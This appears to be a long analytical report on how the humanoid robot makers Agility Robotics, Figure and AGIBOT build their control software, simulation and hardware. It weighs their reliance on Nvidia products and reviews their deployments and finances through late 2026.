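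Agility's older method, described in *How Agility Robotics crosses the Sim2Real gap with NVIDIA Isaac Lab* (Velagapudi, 2024), relies on a physics model running on Digit's own computer. Software uses the model to calculate where the next foot should go, then the torque for each joint, hundreds or thousands of times a second. Digit has 28 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says the method is powerful but requires engineers to list all the physics that might matter. When Digit stumbles, the cause is often something the model leaves out, such as an object caught on the robot.

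With reinforcement learning, most of the computing happens before the robot goes to work. The controller that Agility trains this way is a recurrent network, of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), with fewer than one million parameters. GR00T N1.7 has at least three thousand times as many. At each step t, a recurrent controller calculates

(aₜ, mₜ) = f(oₜ, gₜ, mₜ₋₁)

where o is the sensor readings, g the targets for the hands and torso, a the commands to the joints, and m a memory that the network carries forward to the next step. The memory is useful because a robot can't directly measure how slippery a floor is. The network can infer it from how the body has just responded.

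### Decades of practice in three or four days

Agility trains the controller in Isaac Sim for "decades of simulated time over three or four days". "Decades" implies at least 20 years. If it means 20, the simulation runs roughly 1,800 times faster than real time over four days of training, or 2,400 times faster over three. If it means 30, the range is about 2,700 to 3,700 times. These speeds are totals across many simulated Digits, and they are in line with the cabinet-opening benchmark for Isaac Lab, which runs at about 2,500 times real time.

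Agility trains Digit's controller to follow a moving target for each hand and for the torso. Its software generates these targets by picking random positions and angles, spread evenly over the whole space Digit can reach, and joining them with movements at random speeds. Many research groups instead train humanoid controllers to copy recordings of people. Agility chose not to because such recordings contain many examples of some hand positions and very few at the edges of the robot's reach, where a warehouse robot has to work when, for example, a tote is on the bottom shelf.

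The network earns more reward the closer each hand is to its target in position and rotation. Agility doesn't give the formula, but a typical reward of this kind is

r = exp(−d²/σ² − θ²/ρ²)

where d is the distance between the hand and its target, θ is the angle between them, and σ and ρ set how strict the scoring is. If σ is 10 centimetres and the angle is exactly right, a hand 10 centimetres away earns 0.37 and a hand 2 centimetres away earns 0.96.

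Agility also gives Digit's walking controller a position to reach and hold, whereas most researchers who train legged robots give the controller a speed and direction to match. Matching a speed and direction is easier to learn because the reward is less strict, but small errors add up. If a robot is told to walk at 0.50 metres a second but manages only 0.48, it is 20 centimetres short after ten seconds, and a person or another program has to keep correcting it. With a position to hold, Digit should return to its place after a shove, but it has to keep track of where it is, which is difficult for a walking machine.

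The trained network then runs on the physical Digit with no further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer. Agility showed an early version at GTC in March 2025, where Digit shopped for groceries, and has since shown Digit lifting heavy objects. The demonstrations didn't include fall rates or measured hand errors, so outsiders can't judge how precise or reliable the controller is.

### Why the first policies slipped

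Agility's first policies from Isaac Lab did not transfer nearly as well. According to Velagapudi, the robot walked steadily in simulation, but the real one slipped and slid wildly. The trouble began with the toe plate that Digit lands on at every step. A tiny difference in how the plate meets the floor can determine whether it grips or slips, and therefore where the rest of the body ends up.

Agility spent six months finding out why its simulated toes behaved differently from its real ones. Adding a penalty for slipping to the reward would have been quicker, but Velagapudi compares such additions to duct tape because they cover up a fault without removing its cause. They also accumulate, and eventually nobody can predict how a policy trained on so many rules will behave.

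It found several causes. The simulated foot had a simplified shape, and the simulator did not accurately reproduce how energy passes through Digit's motors and transmissions. Rods attached to the toe plates and lower legs also form closed loops, which the simulator could not solve stably. Newton's Kamino solver handles closed loops and might have saved Agility some of this work, but Agility did it before Newton 1.0 came out.

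As Agility corrected these errors, it could replace a long list of rewards with a handful for things like energy use and symmetry. One of the old rewards amounted to "Stop wiggling your foot". Agility also used the more accurate simulation to explore changes to the robot, including a foot with four contact points instead of a shoe-like tread.

Nvidia's main contribution was speed. Moving from a simulator that ran on ordinary processors to Isaac Lab let Agility run many more experiments and find the problem sooner. The solution came largely from Agility's knowledge of its own hardware, much of which would still be useful in another simulator. According to Nvidia's customer story, Agility already checks its policy by running it in MuJoCo, another simulator, where differences in the contact physics expose weaknesses. Running a finished policy is far less demanding than training one, so this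 setup is only a first step toward an alternative to Isaac Lab.

### Nvidia's own controller is much larger

Nvidia's researchers also built a whole-body controller, but with a very different method. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy human motion capture frame by frame, then ran it on Unitree's G1 humanoid.

| | Agility's controller | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Digit | Unitree G1 |
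| Parameters | Under 1 million | 1.2 million to 42 million |
| What it learns to follow | Random hand and torso targets | 611 hours of human motion |
| Training time | Three or four days | Seven days on 128 GPUs |
| Nvidia simulation tool | Isaac Sim | Isaac Lab |
| Result on the physical robot | Demonstrations | 123 of 124 motions completed |

The largest SONIC network is more than 40 times the size of Agility's. Nvidia's team started with about 700 hours of recordings and removed motions, such as climbing stairs or sitting down, that the G1 could not perform in an empty simulated world. The remaining 317,189 clips include walking, dancing, gestures and sword fighting.

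More parameters did help. On types of motion missing from the training data, the smallest SONIC network, with only 1.2 million parameters, succeeded 98.0% of the time in simulation and the largest 99.6%, which cuts failures by four-fifths. But the smallest network's success rate also suggests why Agility can manage with a small one, since balance and arm movement don't take billions of parameters, at least when another model handles vision and planning.

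SONIC's training data also supports Agility's objection to motion capture. Clips of object handling and tool use make up under 8% of the data, while combat makes up 16%. That mix is reasonable for a robot meant to move in as many ways as a person, but poor for one that lifts totes all day. Nobody has published a test of the two controllers on the same robot and task, so it is unclear which approach works better in a warehouse.

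Both teams had the most trouble with the feet, which had taken up six months of Agility's time. SONIC was trained with far more data and computing than Agility's controller, but when Luo and colleagues moved it from simulation to the real G1, the average error at the feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7 millimetres. In the upper body it hardly changed, going from 21.8 to 22.2.

The two controllers also take instructions in different forms. Agility's accepts ordinary positions and angles, which an engineer can type in. SONIC can follow head and wrist positions too, but for whole-body tasks Nvidia connected it to the GR00T N1.5 model through a learned code of 64 numbers. With this code, the G1 walked to a bin, stepped on the pedal and threw in a can in six of ten attempts. When GR00T sent explicit body poses, every attempt failed. A company that adopted this combination would tie its upper-level model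 closely to one controller, whereas Agility can more easily change the model above its controller.

### What Agility builds itself or gets elsewhere

In Agility's grocery demonstration, an object detector found items in the camera image, software converted their locations into 3D positions, and a fixed sequence of steps determined where the controller moved Digit's hands. Agility then used a research preview of Gemini, Google's general AI model, to direct the same controller. The trial shows that Agility can change the source of the instructions without replacing the network that carries them out, but it doesn't show that Gemini could run a warehouse robot all day.

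Agility calls this arrangement its control hierarchy. It develops skills by combining conventional robot control, demonstrations recorded by teleoperation, and reinforcement learning, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). It trains its models on Amazon's cloud service, in tens of thousands of simulated scenarios at once. Nvidia is still part of the process, because Agility has separately said that it uses Nvidia GPUs in the cloud.

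The software a warehouse manager would see is Agility Arc. At a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, wheeled robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them onto conveyors. Arc coordinates these handovers, and staff also use it to map the building, define the work and deal with faults. Nvidia's Omniverse tools have a smaller role in planning. Agility and the car-parts maker Schaeffler use them to build virtual copies of bins, shelves and other equipment before Digit arrives.

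No published account describes Agility using GR00T. The evidence that it uses Cosmos is only slightly stronger. In March 2025, the company announced that it had early access to Cosmos but didn't describe any use of it (Agility Robotics, 2025). Nvidia's February 2026 customer story lists only Omniverse and Isaac as the products involved, and its March 2026 press release is no more specific.

### Digit 5 uses IGX Thor

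For a time, Agility seemed to be moving to Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer. In August 2025, the company said it wanted Thor so that Digit could run larger models for handling objects and understanding its surroundings. In September, Agility Robotics (2025) said Digit's onboard computing was moving from Nvidia's RTX hardware towards Jetson Thor. Fierce Sensors reported that the new computer was for the "sixth generation" of Digit, and Nvidia said the fifth already contained a Jetson. These generation numbers don't match Agility's product names, since its current robot was still Digit 4.

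Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, instead runs at least some of its software on a related Nvidia computer, IGX Thor (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*). Agility plans to standardise its onboard computing on IGX Thor, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. IGX Thor is an industrial product with built-in safety functions, which are probably why Agility chose it.

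So far, Digit robots have worked in cells that keep people at a distance. Agility wants Digit 5 to work near people, which is hard to make safe because the robot is always balancing. A factory arm can cut its power and stop, but a standing humanoid would collapse if it cut its power, and Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms. Agility is therefore designing it to avoid a person, stop, or sit down, depending on the situation. An independent safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection.

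In June 2026 Agility became the first company to adopt Halos for Robotics, Nvidia's safety system for robots that work around people. Agility has built IGX Thor and the Halos Core software component into Digit's own system for detecting safety risks, according to 智东西's report on the launch, *英伟达发布首个全栈物理AI安全系统，Agility率先上车* (2026). Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory that prepares robot makers for approval by certification bodies such as TÜV Rheinland.

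If Agility gets Digit 5 certified with an Nvidia computer and Nvidia safety software, changing either would probably mean repeating part of the safety assessment. That could tie Agility to Nvidia more firmly than Isaac Sim does.

### How much work Digit has done

Lam (2025) reported in *'Hardest-working' humanoid robot hits milestone after moving 100,000 warehouse totes* that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch by November 2025. GXO signed its commercial contract with Agility in June 2024. If the count began then, the average is about 200 totes a day. A single robot moving one tote a minute would finish that in under three and a half hours. The total therefore shows that Digit can do paid work over a long period, but not that it does a large share of the site's work.

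Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all customers. It gave the same figure in June and in November 2026, so the figure may be out of date. That is about seven and a half years of operation, which Isaac Sim simulates in less than two days of training at the speeds calculated above. Some of the hours predate the new controller, so not all of them are evidence that it is reliable. Nvidia says Agility has moved controllers trained in simulation into real warehouses and factories, but doesn't say how many robots use them.

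Agility counts nine customer sites, though 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) notes that the count includes sites where Digit is about to start. Schaeffler uses Digit to load and unload washing-machine housings at a plant in South Carolina. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the online retailer Mercado Libre are also customers. Amazon, an investor, has completed several pilots. When GeekWire asked in June whether Amazon was an active customer, Agility said only that it looked forward to working with Amazon again once the next Digit was out. GXO plans to add Digits at two more sites in early 2027, starting with Digit 4.

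### Revenue, losses and one large order

Agility published its accounts in September 2026, in a merger document called an S-4. 智东西 gives these figures for 2025:

| Item | 2025, US$ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.78 |
| Cost of goods sold | 4.47 |
| Research and development | 91.6 |
| Sales and administration | 45.8 |
| Operating loss | 140 |
| Net loss | 138 |

Revenue was nearly six times the 2024 figure, but almost two-thirds of it came from related parties, meaning companies with another connection to Agility. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), a venture investor's close reading of the S-4, traces most of this to one unnamed investor that bought five robots at $210,000 each. Income from renting robots was tiny. The category that included it totaled $213,349, enough to pay for about 25 months of one robot's work at Agility's planned rate of $8,500 a month.

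Agility used almost $100 million in cash during 2025 and had $103 million left at the end of the year. Management warned that without the merger, the company could not be sure of funding itself for another year. The auditor, Grant Thornton, expressed "substantial doubt" about Agility's ability to continue operating.

However, Agility reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5. All of it comes from one three-year rental contract for 1,000 robots, and it depends on milestones, features and specifications that Agility has yet to meet. The buyer is another related party, according to 智东西. If it orders at least 1,000 robots, it receives 453 warrants, or rights to buy Agility shares, for each robot. The warrants vest as the robots go into service, and Agility will deduct their value from its revenue. The order is therefore a sign of serious interest, although Agility is partly paying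 the customer to place it.

Agility first has to finish Digit 5. In March 2025, it was preparing to introduce the robot by the end of that year, according to Contrary Research's *Agility Robotics*. It now expects to supply selected customers in the first half of 2027 and to offer the robot generally by the end of that year. Even so, the S-4 includes a plan for around 800 Digit 5s in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Sankar puts the cost of parts at about $150,000 per robot at launch, so 1,000 rented robots would require $150 million in parts before the rent covered that cost.

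### The listing, and what the filings reveal about Nvidia

Agility's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 5 November 2026, after it merged with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a company set up to take another business public. The shares opened at $11.26, above the $10 used in the deal, which valued Agility at $2.5 billion. Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, breaks down the $465 million raised:

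- $164 million from Churchill's trust account
- $201 million from investors led by Foxconn, which is also trying out GR00T 2
- $100 million from a later funding round

The trust had held about $420 million, so Churchill's shareholders took back roughly 60% of their money. Agility still has several times as much cash as it would have had without the merger. But $465 million would last less than five years at the company's 2025 rate of spending, and building a rental fleet would shorten that.

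Companies use documents like the S-4 to warn investors about suppliers they can't easily replace. The detailed accounts by Crowe, Sankar and 智东西 don't mention any warning about dependence on Nvidia, whose venture arm owns shares in Agility. This is weak evidence that the S-4 contains no such warning, since all three concentrate on revenue, costs and financing. Sankar reports that Agility's only contractual obligations were $6.3 million in office leases, so it had not committed to buying a large number of Nvidia computers. It will need at least 1,000 of them to fill the Digit 5 order if the robot's design doesn't change.

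## Figure: a humanoid maker with its own robot model

Figure, a San Jose company that the entrepreneur Brett Adcock founded in 2022, runs its humanoids on its own model, Helix. Helix does the job that Nvidia's GR00T does for the companies that adopt it. Agility, by contrast, has tried one of Google's models on top of its own balance controller.

The first Helix, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body. Helix 02, from early 2026, controls the whole robot, including the legs. Figure announced Helix 2.5, the newest version with published results, on 17 September 2026 after testing it in 30 homes that its robots had not entered before.

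### From an instruction to the motors

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three networks that run at different speeds. It doesn't give sizes for the upper two, so the sizes in the table come from *Helix*, Figure's post on the first version. System 2's speed and the teleoperation data also come from that post.

| Network | Job | Outputs per second | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
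| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction | 7 to 9 | 7 billion | Internet images and text, then about 500 hours of teleoperation |
| System 1 | Chooses a target position for every joint | 200 | 80 million | The same teleoperation |
| System 0 | Keeps the robot balanced while it follows those targets | 1,000 | 10 million | Over 1,000 hours of human motion, in simulation |

Each network passes its output to the next:

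z = S₂(images, instruction)

q = S₁(cameras, touch, joint positions, z)

u = S₀(joint positions, body motion, q)

Here z is a list of numbers that summarises what to do, q is the set of joint targets and u is the set of motor commands. If someone tells the robot to carry the bowls to the counter, System 2 finds the bowls and the counter and encodes the goal in z, but it doesn't plan footsteps. System 1 works out how the legs, trunk, arms and fingers should move, and System 0 adjusts the motors so that the robot doesn't tip over with its arms full.

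At these speeds, System 1 produces about 25 sets of joint targets for each new z, and System 0 corrects the motors five times for each set. If a bowl starts to slip, System 1 can tighten the fingers before System 2 processes the scene again. It can do this partly because Figure 03, the current robot, has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip.

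System 0 is the neural network that controls the whole body of Figure's robot. Figure converts recordings of people into movements that fit the robot's joints, then uses reinforcement learning to train System 0 to reproduce them. Engineers therefore don't have to design separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Nvidia's SONIC controller also learns by copying human motion, whereas Agility avoids such recordings because they contain few examples of people reaching for awkward places. That shortage probably matters less for a housework robot, since people already make most of the movements it needs. System 0 is at least ten times the size of Agility's controller and within the range of sizes Nvidia tried for SONIC. Figure's post doesn't give fall rates or tracking errors, so it is impossible to tell which of the three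 balances best.

### Four minutes with a dishwasher

In Figure's main demonstration video for Helix 02, a robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes in cabinets across the kitchen, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it. The task takes four minutes and 61 actions, with no human intervention. With both hands full, the robot nudges a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with its foot.

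If the robot succeeded at each action 99% of the time, it would complete all 61 without a mistake in only 54% of attempts, though it can recover from some mistakes. A single successful video doesn't show how many attempts came before it, and Figure's post gives no success rate. The post also gives none for the shorter demonstrations, in which the robot unscrews a bottle cap, picks a pill out of an organiser, pushes exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe and takes metal parts from a cluttered box.

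The kitchen was probably also familiar to the robot. Figure trained Helix 02 with data from the places where the robot would work, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of the later model. That approach is reasonable for one factory but would be expensive for a million homes, because someone would have to collect data in every one.

### The test in 30 unfamiliar homes

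For Helix 2.5, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had Figure 03 robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. It collected no data in the homes beforehand and did not adjust the model between them.

The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports. The marking was strict. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* sets out the rules:

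- In the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys.
- It had to fold the towel completely and place it in a basket.
- On the bed, it had to bring the pillows and the corners of the duvet into the top third and leave the duvet flat.
- A partly finished task earned nothing, and one safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", but only the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. Figure had already collected examples of all three chores in other places and used them to train a separate policy for each chore from one base model. The test therefore measured whether a robot that can already make a bed can make an unfamiliar one. Figure's percentage shouldn't be compared with Nvidia's 40% for GR00T 2 without demonstrations, which was a harder test because that robot had no examples of the task at all.

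The more informative comparison is with Figure's own control, a second model with the same design, settings and chore data that was not first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people. The control succeeded in only 9% of trials. Since Figure changed nothing else and the evaluators did not know which model they were watching, the experiment is good evidence that video of people can improve a humanoid's work in new places. Each tested chore made up less than 2% of Index, so the gain did not come from a collection dominated by those chores.

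Helix 2.5 also needed half as much chore data to match the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site. Like Nvidia, Figure found that performance rose predictably with more human data.

A 56% success rate is still far too low for a household product. If the three chores are equally difficult and failures are independent, a robot would complete all three in a home about 18% of the time. The robot is also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes parts of the roughly four hours of video that Figure released. Tidying a room took about a minute and a half, with a person handing the robot the basket, but folding four towels took more than five minutes. In one clip the robot failed to grasp the last toy, changed its angle and tried again, a kind of recovery long tasks require.

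### Index, and how much data Figure now collects

Figure began gathering human video on a large scale in 2025. Its post *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property investor, to record people's everyday activity from their own viewpoint. Brookfield owns more than 100,000 homes, but Figure hasn't necessarily filmed in all of them. The post also reported that a robot had learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone.

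Index now receives videos from many more people. Adcock told employees in November that 210,000 people in 112 countries upload videos each week and that Figure receives 81 minutes of training data every second (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*). In September the rate was about 35 minutes a second. At the November rate of about 117,000 hours a day, Figure would match the 402,730 hours of human video behind GR00T 2 in less than four days.

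That amount is plausible, since it works out at under four hours a week for each uploader, but it is a poor measure of the data's quality. Phone videos of someone's kitchen don't record finger positions or grip force, and many videos of the same few chores add less than a smaller, more varied set. Figure also buys or receives data from 51 outside producers, though Adcock said its own collection had become larger than all of theirs combined.

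Figure built Helix 02 on an existing vision-language model, so Helix 02 inherited some of another developer's training. The company started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pre-trained it only on Index, as 腾讯科技 explains. Figure's claim to build its own robot model is therefore stronger for Helix 2.5 than for the earlier versions.

### Which parts come from Nvidia

The evidence is strong for the processors that train Helix and weak for almost everything else.

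| Item | Nvidia product | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Training processors | Data-centre GPUs | Figure and its supplier Nscale |
| Computer in Figure 02, the previous robot | RTX GPU | An anonymous web page |
| Computer in Figure 03 | Unclear | No firm source |
| Simulation software | Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | Nvidia alone |
| World model | Cosmos | Nvidia alone |

In its 2025 funding announcement, available as Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*, Figure said it was building up Nvidia GPUs for training and simulation, among other things. It is due to get many more through a multi-year partnership with Nscale (2026), a London company that rents out AI computers, announced on 3 September 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nscale Figure deal*, puts the supply at up to 100,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, to be installed in Barstow, Texas. The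 first are due in the second half of 2027, so they had no part in training Helix 2.5.

Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with varied physical conditions. Isaac Lab is designed for this kind of training, but so are other programs, including the version of MuJoCo that runs on GPUs. Figure doesn't name a simulator or any Nvidia product in its Helix 02 post. Nvidia has listed Figure as a user of Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab since August 2025. The listing may well be accurate, but neither the Helix 02 post nor the funding announcement confirms it, and Nvidia's list doesn't link Isaac to System 0 specifically.

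The evidence that Figure uses Cosmos is even weaker, because it comes from one sentence about ten humanoid makers and three products. Figure could use Cosmos to vary the lighting and furniture in its recordings, but it needs this less than most companies do because people in 112 countries already send it videos of different rooms.

Figure said in its first Helix post that the model runs entirely on low-power onboard GPUs, one for System 1 and one for System 2, but did not name the manufacturer. *Figure Helix*, an anonymous web page about the model, lists an Nvidia RTX GPU in Figure 02. It's unclear whether Figure 03 uses the same hardware, Jetson Thor or something else.

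### Why Figure stopped working with OpenAI

OpenAI, one of Figure's investors, supplied the company with AI models until February 2025, when Adcock ended the partnership. According to The Decoder, his reason was that AI models were becoming commodities. If every robot maker can rent a similar language model, renting one gives none of them an advantage, and the difficult part is building the model that controls a particular robot's body.

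Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids*, an investor research report, adds that Figure wanted to design hardware and AI together to make its robots work better and cost less. Figure also makes its own batteries and motor units. Figure 03's hands show why designing hardware and AI together could help. Figure added palm cameras and touch sensors, then trained System 1 to depend on them. An outside model that had never received readings from those sensors would need much further training before it could use them to pick up a pill.

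Adcock's argument also works against Figure, because robot models may become commodities too. Nvidia already gives away GR00T N1.7 and 100,000 hours of human video. If a free model can soon fold towels as well as Helix, Figure will have spent billions of dollars on a model when its competitors can download a comparable one.

Figure's spending is very large for a company of its size. Its agreement with Nscale starts at $3.5 billion, about 38 times what Agility spent on research and development in 2025. Koetsier (2026) notes in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* that Figure had raised only $1.9 billion when it signed. By contrast, a company that has adapted GR00T to its robot can add a task with one desktop graphics card.

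Figure and Nvidia also duplicate some of each other's work. Each has paid to film people, trained a model on the videos and measured how performance improves with more video. Members of Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition contribute data and share in the result. Figure can download what Nvidia publishes, if the licence allows it, but has to wait for publication. Other robot makers don't help it find faults in Helix.

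So far, Index is the best argument for Figure's approach. The company appears to collect human video faster than Nvidia did for GR00T 2, and its controlled test shows that such video helps. But without a trial of Helix and GR00T 2 on the same robot and chores, nobody outside Figure can say whether its own model is worth the extra cost.

### What it would take to change suppliers

The simulator would probably be the easiest to replace. Figure would have to transfer its virtual robot to the new program, match the simulated motors and feet to the real ones again, and retrain a network of 10 million parameters. Training such a small network takes little compute compared with the rest of Helix. Matching the physics could take much longer than the training, as Agility's six months of work on Digit's toes suggests. Figure would also have to check that System 1 still works with the new System 0,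 because System 1 has learned how the robot responds to its targets. Index and the recordings of human motion would remain usable.

Changing the processors that train Helix would be harder. Google and AMD sell alternatives, but most AI software runs first and best on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Figure would need to adapt its training code and check that it got the same results. The larger obstacle is Figure's contract with Nscale, which covers Nvidia hardware and which the two companies intend to expand beyond $6 billion. Figure would still have to pay for Nvidia computers even if a competitor offered a faster chip in 2028.

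A different onboard computer would need a new circuit board, cooling and power supply, and Helix would have to run on it without missing deadlines. System 0 has one millisecond to produce each command. Even if it averages half a millisecond, the robot could stumble if one command in a thousand takes ten. Figure would then have to repeat its safety tests and support two kinds of computer while older robots remained in use. Such a change makes the most sense between robot generations. Figure has finished designing its next robot, Figure 04, so it has probably already chosen that robot's computer.

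### Work at BMW

Figure's best-documented customer is BMW, whose plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used the older Figure 02 for 11 months. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on fixtures for welding. Figure says it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars, as reported in 智东西's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026).

Figure's totals work out to an average of 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and three parts for each car. Figure describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but 1,250 hours would fill only 125 of those shifts, and the 11-month trial had nearly twice as many weekdays. So the robot seems to have worked the full schedule for only part of the trial. Figure reported few hardware faults. The totals don't include how often a person had to step in, which would matter to a factory manager.

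By late June 2026, Figure 03 was at the plant to do a more varied job. Boeriu (2026) reports in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* that the robot sorts parts into the order the assembly line needs, a task called sequencing. The carts and bins never arrive in quite the same position, and parts may be shifted or partly hidden. Running Helix 02, the robot picks up thin metal pieces, steps sideways to keep its balance, places each piece in the right slot and pulls heavy wheeled carts.

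Sacra's *Figure AI* reports 40 Figure 03s at BMW, but neither BMW nor Figure has clearly confirmed that number. Sacra also says Figure rents out its robots for a monthly fee instead of selling them, so its income depends on how long customers keep them.

### Robots built and money raised

In November Adcock announced that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 and that the robot costs 90% less than its predecessor. If Sacra's number for BMW is right, the plant has about 4% of those robots, and it is unclear how many of the others are with paying customers. Figure needs many itself for testing and for recording training data.

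Other items from the same meeting are plans or untested claims. The design of Figure 04 is finished, and Adcock compared it to the first iPhone. He also said that a new model trained on Index showed a first sign of general intelligence in robots, and called it "baby AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Koetsier's summary includes no test results for the model. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that by early December Adcock was promising robots that could work for hours in unfamiliar homes. It also mentions a lawsuit over safety. Tasks in the September trial lasted a few minutes, and robots failed 44% of them.

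Investors have valued Figure far above what it has shown so far. Its 2025 round raised over $1 billion, some of it from Nvidia, and valued the company at $39 billion, more than 15 times Agility's value in its stock market listing. *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B* (Blake, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Figure was in talks for another $1 billion from Nvidia. The $38 billion excludes the new money, so the total would be $39 billion, the same as a year earlier. It is unclear whether the companies reached a deal.

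Adcock said in November that Figure had more than $2 billion in cash. That exceeds the $1.9 billion it had raised by early September, even before subtracting four years of spending, so it must have received new money. Some of it likely came from Nscale, which took a stake of undisclosed size in Figure as part of their agreement. $2 billion would cover less than three-fifths of the initial $3.5 billion computing bill. Figure will probably pay that bill over several years, as the GPUs come into use, but it must also build robots and pay employees. BMW's monthly fees for 40 robots would cover very little of the computing bill.

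## AGIBOT: a Chinese humanoid maker adopting GR00T

AGIBOT is a Shanghai company that Peng Zhihui, a former Huawei engineer, co-founded in 2023. It had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, about 20 times as many as Figure has built of its current model. Of the five younger companies in Nvidia's March announcement, it is the only one Nvidia names as adopting GR00T. But AGIBOT also develops its own robot models, and the published uses of GR00T on its robots are all research.

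### Where GR00T runs on AGIBOT's robots

According to Nvidia, AGIBOT and four other companies are adopting GR00T "to accelerate industrial deployments of their humanoids". The announcement doesn't specify a version, robot, task or site. Other publications fill in some of this:

| GR00T version | AGIBOT robot | Who used it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1.5 | G2 | Academic-style study | Four tabletop tasks |
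| N1.6 | G1 | Nvidia | Testing the new model |
| N1.7 | G1 | Nvidia | Validation before release |
| N1.7 | G2, simulated | AGIBOT | Comparison with other models |

AGIBOT's G1, also called Genie 1, and its newer G2 each have two arms and a torso on a wheeled base, so GR00T can control their arms without a whole-body controller. AGIBOT's G1 is unrelated to Unitree's G1, which walks.

The N1.5 study, *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), is the most specific. Researchers steered a G2 through 224 attempts at opening a drawer, putting a cube in a bowl, putting a cup on a plate and stacking cups. They then post-trained GR00T on the 203 successful attempts, about 50 per task. This is a typical laboratory project, far from use on a production line.

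AGIBOT may be running private trials of GR00T with customers. If so, it would be ahead of most of the industry, since ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, found little evidence of large, revenue-earning deployments of GR00T or Cosmos. For now, "adopting" probably means that AGIBOT supports GR00T on its robots and tests it alongside other models.

### AGIBOT's own models and data

AGIBOT describes its technology as a loop with five parts: data, a simulator, a foundation model, a world simulator and an agent that helps deploy robots. GR00T could replace only the foundation model.

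AGIBOT's first widely known model, GO-1, came out in 2025 and is a VLA with an intermediate step. During training, one network takes pairs of video frames and learns a short code for the change between them, such as a hand closing around a cup. The main model then learns to predict these codes from an image and an instruction, and a final network turns them into joint movements. Learning the codes requires only video, so GO-1, like a world action model, can also learn from ordinary recordings of people.

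A newer model, ACoT-VLA, comes from researchers at AGIBOT and Beihang University in Beijing. It drafts a rough movement, then uses the draft to guide the precise one. *ACoT-VLA* (2026) reports a test on a physical G1, which had to wipe up a stain, pour water and pick out a named object. The model succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on average, compared with 61.0% for π0.5 and 33.8% for π0, two models from the American startup Physical Intelligence. The lead over π0.5 is too small to settle which model is better, since the test covered only three tasks.

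AGIBOT's dataset, AgiBot World, has probably had more influence than its models. Operators remotely guided the company's robots through everyday and industrial tasks, and AGIBOT published the recordings. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a paper on another robot model, puts the dataset at more than a million trajectories (recorded movements) across 217 tasks. *SCAP* (2026) lists 2,344 hours from the Beta edition and 441 from the 2026 edition.

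Other developers depend on these recordings too. After cleaning, AGIBOT's real and simulated data made up 29% of the hours in the *SCAP* collection. In *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), 18% of the real-robot images came from AGIBOT's G1. A company that buys a G1 can therefore choose among several models already trained on data from that robot.

### What AGIBOT added to Isaac Sim

AGIBOT's simulator, Genie Sim, is built on Isaac Sim. AGIBOT (2026) announced version 3.0 in January as "integrated with NVIDIA Isaac Sim". In *Genie Sim 3.0*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe software that uses Isaac Sim's programming interfaces to produce scene files for Isaac Sim. They plan collision-free arm movements with cuRobo, an Nvidia tool that runs on GPUs.

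AGIBOT's main addition is a way to create scenes from a written request. Suppose an engineer asks for three yellow cubes scattered on a table:

1. A language model turns the request into a list of objects and their positions relative to one another.
2. The software searches a library of 5,140 objects. It represents each object's description as 2,048 numbers and looks for those closest to the numbers for "yellow cube", usually within 200 milliseconds.
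3. The language model writes a short program that places the objects, leaving some details to chance.
4. The software runs this program repeatedly, producing thousands of different scenes within minutes.

AGIBOT can also copy a real room into simulation. A worker walks through the room with a handheld laser scanner, and the software builds a realistic image of it and a solid surface that simulated objects can touch.

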